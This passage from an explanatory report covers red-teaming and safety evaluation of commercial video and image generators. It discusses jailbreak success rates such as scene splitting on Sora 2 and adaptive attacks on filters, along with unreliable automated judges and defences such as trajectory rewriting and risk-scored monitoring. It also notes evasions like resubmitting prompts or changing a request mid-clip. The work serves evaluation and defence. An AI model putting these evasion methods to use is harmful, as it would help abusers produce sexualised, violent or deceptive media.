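| Dimension | Prompts | What counts as a failure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 780 | A harmful clip | From 10% of requests for Nova Reel to 40% for Pika |
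| Hallucination | 1,650 | A clip that doesn't match the prompt | Luma was most accurate, at 68% |
| Fairness | 1,086 | Skewed or historically false depictions of groups | In scenes that invite stereotypes, every model favoured white and younger people |
| Privacy | 1,000 | A copy of a training video | Copying was rare, but VideoCrafter2 sometimes reproduced watermarks from copyrighted footage |
| Adversarial robustness | 329 | A mistake caused by a deliberately altered prompt | Models struggled most with counting and with the positions of objects |

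Adversarial robustness here is different from red teaming because the altered prompts made the models do things like draw the wrong number of objects, which doesn't break a content rule.

Bias is hard for a filter to catch because no single clip shows it. One video of a young white doctor is unobjectionable, but if 95 of 100 requests for a doctor produce one, the problem appears only when someone compares the clips. Google's finding about Veo 3 and lighter skin is an example. To detect this kind of bias, testers need to generate many clips from neutral prompts and count who appears in them.

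Potter and colleagues' safety results are useful because the researchers ran the same prompts on every product. All seven models did badly on physical harm, such as rapid flashing, and on intellectual property. Two of the researchers worked at Amazon, which makes Nova Reel, the model with the lowest rate of harmful clips. Nova Reel refused many prompts, which makes the low rate plausible, but it would be reassuring if people with no connection to Amazon repeated the tests.

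An overall score can hide a safety problem. Luma had the highest average across the five dimensions, around 70 out of 100, but it produced harmful clips more often than Nova Reel. A company choosing a generator for schools would care more about the safety score than the average.

#### Image generators and unreliable judges

Image generators are cheaper to test than video generators. In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) at White Circle ran thousands of generations on commercial image generators. They used an automated search to find approaches that worked, then tested the best five. For each prompt, they made three images and counted a success if any broke the rule being tested. Their main comparison covered female nudity, which all the products forbid.

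| Generator | Successful prompts, by automated judge | Successful prompts, confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 24.44% | 13.33% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 15.80% | 9.47% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 5.06% | 3.27% |

Human reviewers confirmed only 55% to 65% of the attacks that the judge had marked as successful, even though the researchers had carefully calibrated the judge. The reviewers belonged to the research team, so they had some stake in the result, but they counted only explicit violations and left out borderline ones.

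These rates apply to an attacker who has used up to 2,500 generations to learn what works. The confirmed rates during that search were lower, at 5.16%, 5.72% and 1.52%. A casual user would probably succeed even less often.

The three products also ranked differently on other harms. DALL·E 3 was the weakest on nudity but the strongest on self-injury, where annotators confirmed a successful attack for 0.9% of prompts, compared with an estimated 47.0% for Nano Banana 2. GPT-Image-2 did best on nudity but had estimated rates of 19.1% for graphic violence and 31.0% for hate. These figures are rough, because the team had to use a different model to write the self-injury prompts for DALL·E 3 and its annotators agreed less about these other harms than about nudity. Even so, a product's low nudity rate is clearly a poor guide to its other safeguards.

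Kharlapenko and colleagues also rechecked earlier attack methods and found that many published successes came from inaccurate judging of the outputs. Across four generators, NudeNet, a widely used nudity detector, found only 5% to 24% of the violations that people confirmed. The model InternVL2 found 79% to 95%, but most of the images it flagged were acceptable.

In one case, an earlier method seemed to succeed on DALL·E 3 with 17 of 33 prompts, or 52%, when NudeNet was the judge. The calibrated judge found three violating images in the same 990 generations, or 0.3%. Part of that drop comes from counting images instead of prompts. Three images could come from at most three prompts, so the success rate per prompt under the calibrated judge was at most 9%, compared with 52% under NudeNet.

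The researchers reconstructed their rivals' methods as best they could, and some of the originals relied on private data, so the originals may do better than these results suggest. But flaws in the reconstructions can't explain why two judges rated the same images so differently.

#### Findings without a rate

Some outside tests show that a failure exists without measuring how common it is. In June 2026 the British security company Mindgard found that it could get ChatGPT to make violent and sexualised images without directly asking for them, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026). OpenAI added safeguards after the BBC reported the finding, but Mindgard then said it had found ways round those too.

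The Brennan Center's election tests were similar in this respect. Such findings help a developer fix a specific weakness, and one serious example may be reason enough to act. But the findings can't show whether one product is safer than another.

### Why the developers' and outsiders' rates differ

*Jailbreaking on Text-to-Video Models via Scene Splitting Strategy* reports a 68.6% success rate on Sora 2 over 220 prompts, with up to 15 attempts at each and GPT-4o as the judge. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's results, in which its filters caught at least 95% of the unsafe clips in every category it reported.

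Suppose a team tests a product with 100 goals and makes 15 attempts at each, for 1,500 requests in total. The prompt filter stops 500. The other 1,000 produce 600 clips that the rules allow and 400 that they forbid. The output filter blocks 380 of the forbidden clips and misses 20, across 16 goals. A second judge with a broader definition of harm also counts some of the allowed clips, such as those of fistfights, as harmful, which adds 45 goals to the 16.

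| What the team reports | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden clips that the output filter missed, as in the Sora 2 card | 20 of 400 | 5% |
| Requests that gave the user a forbidden clip, as in the Images 2.5 card | 20 of 1,500 | 1.3% |
| Goals with at least one forbidden clip | 16 of 100 | 16% |
| Goals with at least one success, according to the second judge | 61 of 100 | 61% |

All four figures describe the same product on the same day. The example also shows why the 4.7% calculated for Images 2.5 isn't equivalent to Sora 2's similar miss rates. OpenAI's "blocked" column for images includes requests refused before the model generated an image. In the imaginary test, the same calculation would give 20 / (500 + 380 + 20), or 2.2%, although the output filter missed 5%.

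Repeated attempts explain part of the gap for the real Sora 2. Its filters missed 4.9% of violent and gory clips. If every attempt produced such a clip and each clip had an independent 4.9% chance of getting through, an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts 53% of the time. The outside researchers succeeded with 95% of their violence prompts, so something else must have contributed.

They also revised their prompts after each failure. OpenAI measured its filters on a fixed set of clips, whereas an attacker who adapts can look for the kinds of clip that the filters handle worst. As with TEAR, GPT-4o both guided the revisions and judged the results, so some of the reported successes may be errors in its judging.

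The definition of harm probably matters as much. The researchers took their prompts and criteria from T2VSafetyBench, which classifies as unsafe some clips that many products allow. Their results on Sora 2 varied widely across the benchmark's categories, with 20 prompts in each.

| Category | Original benchmark prompts | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 0% | 10% |
| Gore | 5% | 55% |
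| Violence | 30% | 95% |
| Disturbing content | 50% | 75% |
| Misinformation | 70% | 75% |

For pornography, where OpenAI's rules and the benchmark's would mostly match, none of the original prompts worked and the attack succeeded with two out of 20. For misinformation, the original prompts worked 70% of the time. That result doesn't conflict with OpenAI's table, which gives no miss rate for misinformation. Some of the clips probably showed invented events that Sora's rules allowed.

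OpenAI's figures and those of outside testers are closer for still images. In OpenAI's test of ChatGPT Images 2.0, unsafe sexual images got past the safeguards for 2.07% of prompts, apparently 4 out of 193. Kharlapenko and colleagues confirmed successful attacks for 3.27% of their prompts on GPT-Image-2, which appears to be the same model offered through the API. They used different prompts, looked only for female nudity and allowed three attempts per prompt. But the confidence interval for OpenAI's figure is about 0.6% to 5%, so the two results are compatible.

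A 95% catch rate may make Sora 2's filters sound safer than they are. OpenAI's table doesn't show how often a persistent abuser would get at least one forbidden clip. The outside study's method was closer to how such a person would behave, but it didn't use OpenAI's rules. A more useful test would combine the two approaches, with testers who adapt, a fixed limit on attempts, and people who judge the clips by the product's own policy.

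### What developers could publish safely

Developers have good reasons to keep some details secret. Abusers could reuse a list of prompts that worked, and even a detailed description of a filter's weak points could help them. Outside researchers face the same problem. Kharlapenko and colleagues plan to release their code and their judging criteria for nudity, graphic violence and self-injury. They are withholding the criteria for hate and suicide, along with the successful prompts, the attack strategies and the unsafe images.

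A developer might also worry that readers will misunderstand the figures. The Images 2.5 prompts were meant to cause failures, and OpenAI warns that the rates don't represent normal use. A newspaper could still report that the product shows unsafe images to one user in 90. A company that publishes its failures may also look worse than a competitor that publishes nothing.

But these reasons don't justify leaving out the number of clips, the number of attempts or the judge's error rate, none of which would help anyone get past a filter. A rate for each category reveals a little more, since it shows which filter is weakest, though abusers can learn that by trying the product. OpenAI has already published such rates for two systems.

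Reporting the number of clips tested would be the easiest addition and would make the existing figures much more useful. If the 95.10% catch rate for violence and gore came from 1,000 unsafe clips, the true rate is probably between 93.6% and 96.3%. If it came from 100, the range is about 89% to 98%, which means the filter could be missing between one unsafe clip in 50 and one in nine.

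## From findings to fixes and a release decision

When testers confirm that a forbidden clip reached the user, the developer has to find out why before choosing a fix. Suppose a test ends with 40 such clips. In 16 of them, the output filter examined a harmful frame but scored it just under the threshold for blocking. In 10, the filter never sampled the harmful frame. Eight are harmful only because of the order of their frames, and six show a real person who hadn't agreed to appear. A stricter threshold is the quickest fix, but it addresses only the first 16.

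A chatbot's developer can also train the model to refuse, but many video generators can't refuse, so their developers have to rely more on filters and on the choice of features.

| Remedy | Failures it suits | Main cost | After the developer releases the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter the training data | Content that no customer should get | A new training run and the loss of some legitimate uses | Lasts until someone retrains the model |
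| Remove a concept from the trained model | One narrow, visible thing | Damage to related harmless scenes | Lasts at first, but is often reversible |
| Retrain a filter | A kind of clip that the filter misreads | Labelled examples and possible new mistakes | Users can leave the filter out |
| Move a threshold | Clips that score just under the limit | More over-blocking | Users can change or ignore it |
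| Check the planned sequence before generating | Prompts for scenes that are likely to turn harmful | An extra model call and altered requests | Users can leave the check out |
| Withhold a feature | Harm from an input or edit that the product can't check | Every legitimate use of the feature | Works only if the released model lacks the ability |

The eight clips that are harmful only because of their frame order need a checker that takes that order into account. In *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, even Qwen2.5-VL flagged only 24.1% of 29 such clips when shown them one frame at a time.

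### Changing the model itself

Filtering the training data is the slowest remedy, since the developer has to train the model again. Google filtered Gemini Omni Flash's training videos for safety, among other things, but doesn't specify what it removed. Filtering also can't prevent harm that comes from combining ordinary things. A model that has learned what restaurants and ill people look like can still produce the fake food poisoning clip described earlier.

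Removing a concept from a finished model is cheaper, but tests on image generators suggest that the concept often remains in some form. In *M-ErasureBench* (2025), models with aeroplanes erased stopped drawing them from plain text prompts. The aeroplanes came back when the researchers supplied the concept as numbers learned from example pictures, or started the generation from a processed photograph. *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (2025) reports reviving erased concepts in Flux, a newer type of image model. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026) cites research in which harmless retraining accidentally brought an erased concept back. Concept removal therefore makes an open model harder to misuse but doesn't reliably take the ability away.

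A developer can also steer the model while it generates. Kundu, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling The REINS*, found a direction in a model's internal numbers that separated safe clips from unsafe ones, and pushed the numbers in the safe direction during the early denoising steps. Across nine open video models, the average share of clips that a classifier rated safe rose from 51% to 74% on one set of prompts and from 25% to 46% on another. Picture quality suffered somewhat. An automated judge preferred the steered clip's picture 39% of the time on the first set and 47% on the second, where 50% would mean no difference.

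Anyone running an open model can leave the steering out. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that someone could also reverse it to produce more unsafe content.

*SafeCA* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) instead weakens unusual patterns in the part of the model that connects the prompt to the picture. This adds only about 0.1 seconds per clip. Attacks still succeeded 23% of the time on Open-Sora and 28% on CogVideo, compared with 30% and 34% under the best earlier defence.

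### Predicting where a scene is heading

*TrajShield*, from May 2026, describes a system that checks how a scene is likely to develop before the generator runs. It works in three steps:

1. A language model separates the prompt into the fixed scene, the user's general aim and the action. It divides the action into a beginning, a middle and an end, and fills in anything the user left out.
2. It scores each stage for harmful content, for a dangerous change from the previous stage, and for where the action would lead if it continued. The highest of the three scores counts.
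3. If a stage scores above a threshold, the system rewrites the action from the earliest such stage onwards. The people, place, style and earlier action stay the same.

In the earlier parking lot example, the system would keep the men, the setting and the tension but have them continue arguing instead of fighting. Prompts that score below the threshold go to the generator unchanged.

The researchers tested six commercial generators with 700 prompts from T2VSafetyBench. GPT-4o judged the clips.

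| Generator | Harmful clips without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| PixVerse 5.5 | 70.0% | 15.6% |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 68.9% | 18.1% |
| Kling 2.1 | 51.4% | 17.6% |
| Seedance 1.5 Pro | 69.9% | 18.3% |
| Veo 3.1 | 70.3% | 16.0% |
| Sora 2 | 90.7% | 20.9% |

On Sora 2, 82% of the prompts still worked against a keyword list, and 52% still worked after ordinary rewriting by a language model. Human reviewers gave results close to GPT-4o's.

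However, the starting figure for Sora 2 is surprisingly high. The researchers reported that 96% of the pornography prompts and 100% of the gore prompts worked without any attack, while the scene-splitting study described earlier reported 0% and 5% for original prompts from the same benchmark. The two teams may have chosen different prompts or counted blocked requests differently. Until someone explains the gap, the size of the improvement on Sora 2 is uncertain.

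To test the defence on harmless requests, the researchers used 300 descriptions of everyday activities. On Sora 2, the average score for how well the clip matched the prompt was almost unchanged, at 0.716 with the defence and 0.715 without it. On Veo 3.1, the defence lowered the score from 0.717 to 0.701. Movement stayed about as smooth on both models.

These averages don't show how many harmless prompts the system altered, and prompts about everyday activities rarely come close to the threshold. A boxing match or a battle in a war film would be a harder test. If a director asks for a fight and the system rewrites the prompt to show an argument, the request has failed even though the system didn't refuse it. A team should therefore count unwanted rewrites as well as blocks.

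The choice of language model also matters. On Kling, the share of gore prompts that still produced harmful clips ranged from 16% with Kimi K2 to 42% with Grok 4 Fast. The system works only on text, so it can't account for what an uploaded photograph adds. It also predicts a likely scene without checking the generated video. The product therefore still needs an output filter.

### Saving the expensive check for suspicious moments

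Cao and colleagues also tested a defence that needs less computation, for small open models that stream video in pieces. A small network reads the generator's internal numbers before the frames are produced and gives each piece a risk score. If the score is high, a slower video model checks the finished piece and can stop the clip.

On the main test set, using the risk score to choose which pieces the video model checked took 0.56 seconds per clip, less than a third of the time needed to check every piece. It also interrupted fewer harmless clips, 0.4% instead of 1.8%, but let through slightly more harm. Checking random pieces in about the same time left an average of 37.20 harmful frames instead of 2.35, so the risk score was clearly a better way to choose pieces than random selection.

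The cheaper arrangement did less well when users behaved differently. The table gives the average number of harmful frames that viewers saw.

| Requests | No defence | Video model on suspicious pieces | Video model on every piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test set | 46.25 | 2.35 | 0.91 |
| Reworded to pass the prompt filter | 14.93 | 2.59 | 1.67 |
| Changed partway through the clip | 10.93 | 6.63 | 1.48 |

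When a request changed partway through, the generator's internal numbers still reflected the harmless opening, so the small network often failed to trigger a check.

Cao and colleagues also tested retraining. The original network left 3.89 harmful frames on requests that never named the harm. They retrained it on 366 clips of this kind and tested it on 368 others, and three training runs left between 2.64 and 2.81 harmful frames. The improvement is plausible but uncertain because the confidence intervals overlapped.

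None of the defences described here has results for Gemini Omni, Seedance 2.5 or Kling 4.0.

### Letting the tester adapt

A defence can stop every known attack and still fail against someone who studies it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a paper on language models, argues that a convincing test needs a strong attacker who adapts to the defence. The TrajShield researchers tried four existing attacks, which succeeded about 6% to 21% of the time with the defence on. None was designed to defeat TrajShield, so a persistent attacker might do better.

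Kundu and colleagues' test has the same limitation. They reused an existing attack on one model, Wan2.1, and say that a rival prompt filter's performance collapsed. In their results, the share of safe clips fell from 67% to 61% with that filter and from 52% to 42% with no defence. The filter therefore added slightly more protection under attack than before.

An attacker can weaken a defence simply by resubmitting the same prompt. In Cao and colleagues' study, doing this and keeping whichever clip got past the defence raised the number of harmful frames from 2.53 to 8.28, or from 0.91 to 2.34 when the video model was applied to every piece. The order-aware detector described earlier, used alone, also failed against a search designed to evade it.

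*AEGIS* (2026) reports a better result for an image generator. The attacker had full access to the model and tried to avoid activating the parts that the defence adjusts. The attacker partly avoided them, but the pictures didn't become unsafe. The result is encouraging, though an independent team might find an attack that the researchers missed.

To test its own product this way, a company can give the red team the defence's design, its risk scores and any rewritten prompts. The people who built the defence shouldn't run the test, and everyone should agree on the number of attempts beforehand.

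### Withholding a feature

A company can launch without a feature it can't make safe enough in time, as OpenAI did when it released Sora 2 without letting users upload videos or photographs of people. OpenAI also invited only a limited number of users at first, and said it was concentrating on areas where context mattered most or the risks were still emerging.

Nearly six months later, OpenAI announced that it would accept photographs of people, but it gave no test results. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the safeguards had improved enough or the company had become willing to take more risk.

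Google restricted the editing of recorded speech when it launched Gemini Omni in May, and still appears to be withholding it. In late November, Google DeepMind's *Creating your prompts*, the model's product page, didn't list speech editing among its features. Withholding it deprives film-makers of a way to correct a misspoken line or dub a scene.

The product page advertises a feature close to speech editing. A user supplies a video and a picture of a character, and the character matches the video's movement and dialogue. Testers should check, with a consenting volunteer's photograph, whether this can make a real person appear to say something they never said. If it can, withholding speech editing blocks only one way of making such videos.

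A company should decide before testing which results would hold a feature back, because failures look more acceptable when a launch date is near. For the imaginary generator scoped earlier, the company might decide to delay photograph uploads if testers confirm any sexualised clip of a volunteer. If testers achieve 7 of 50 goals using a photograph, the company would then launch with text alone. If a later test of 50 new goals has no successes, the true success rate could still be as high as 5.8%, so the company might first offer uploads to a small group.

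A small launch limits the damage from common failures but may not reveal rare ones. If one harmless request in 100,000 produces gore, the company needs about 300,000 such requests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At 10,000 requests a day, that takes a month. An open-weights release has no equivalent of a small launch.

### Choosing between two thresholds

Suppose a product generates a million clips a day, and 1,000 of them break the rules. The company can run its output filter at one of two settings.

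| | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 10% | 4% |
| Over-blocking | 1% | 3% |
| Forbidden clips shown | 100 | 40 |
| Harmless clips blocked | 9,990 | 29,970 |
| Total cost if showing one forbidden clip is as bad as blocking 100 harmless ones | 19,990 | 33,970 |
| Total cost if it is as bad as blocking 1,000 | 109,990 | 69,970 |

The strict setting stops 60 more forbidden clips than the lenient one but blocks 19,980 more harmless ones, or 333 for each additional forbidden clip it stops. The lenient setting is therefore better at weights below 333, such as 100, and the strict setting is better at weights above 333, such as 1,000.

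In general, let *q* be the share of generated clips that break the rules, *d* the reduction in the miss rate, and *e* the increase in over-blocking. The strict setting is better if the weight is above

(1 − *q*)*e* / (*qd*).

The weight depends on how bad the company considers each mistake, so it can't be measured. It should also differ between harms. Letting through a copied logo might count as much as wrongly blocking 20 clips, and letting through a sexualised clip of a real person as much as wrongly blocking many thousands, so a single threshold for all harms would be a poor choice.

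The choice also depends on the mix of requests. If 1% of clips made from uploaded photographs break the rules, instead of 0.1%, the choice changes at a weight of only 33. The company could reasonably use the strict setting for requests with photographs and the lenient one for text requests.

A third option is to have people review the clips on which the settings disagree. There would be 20,040 of these a day. At 30 seconds each, reviewers would spend 167 hours a day watching them, and customers would have to wait.

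Neither setting would stop a persistent abuser. If every attempt produces a forbidden clip and the filter's mistakes are independent, the chance of getting at least one clip through in 25 attempts is 93% with the lenient setting and 64% with the strict one. Suspending the account after five blocked clips would reduce those chances to 41% and 18%, without blocking any more clips for most customers.

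### Testing again after every change

A fix can create a new failure elsewhere. A filter trained to recognise staged injuries may start blocking first-aid lessons, and a better generator may produce scenes that the previous version couldn't. The team should therefore rerun its tests after every change to the model, a filter, a threshold or the language model that rewrites prompts.

Even an upgrade that seems unrelated to safety can make old test results unreliable. Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash allows longer clips and, according to Oberoi, is supposed to produce more natural speech. Even with the same filter, longer clips can leave bigger gaps between the frames it samples, and more natural speech could make a fake voice more convincing.

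Reusing the same prompts lets the team compare versions directly. But engineers who see the same failures every week may correct the model's behavior on those prompts without fixing the wider problem. The team also needs a fresh set, written by people who haven't seen the fix. It should run this set on both the old and new versions, because otherwise a lower failure rate might only mean that the fresh prompts were easier.

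The table shows invented results for a filter update.

| Test | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set: forbidden clips shown, from 200 prompts | 24 | 4 |
| Fresh set: forbidden clips shown, from 200 prompts | 22 | 18 |
| Fresh harmless set: clips blocked, from 500 prompts | 10 | 31 |

The drop from 22 to 18 on the fresh set could easily be chance, although the fixed set suggests that the update solved most of the problem. The updated filter also blocks about three times as many harmless clips as the old one. The company should keep the old filter and train the new one on more varied examples.

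Once engineers have used a fresh set of prompts to make changes, it can no longer serve as a fresh test, so the team can add those prompts to the fixed set and write new ones for the next round. The team should also generate clips from new noise each time.

User reports can include cases that no tester thought of. For each confirmed report, the team can write several variations, including harmless ones, then add some to the fixed test set and hold back others for a later test. It should recreate the problem with volunteers or invented people instead of reusing a victim's picture. Suspected child abuse material must go through the legal reporting procedure and must never be added to the test set.

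The number of reports is a poor measure of how often the product fails. Someone whose face appears in a private clip may never learn it exists, while one clip that spreads widely can bring thousands of complaints. The team should also review a random sample of finished clips, within its privacy rules, to look for failures that nobody reported.
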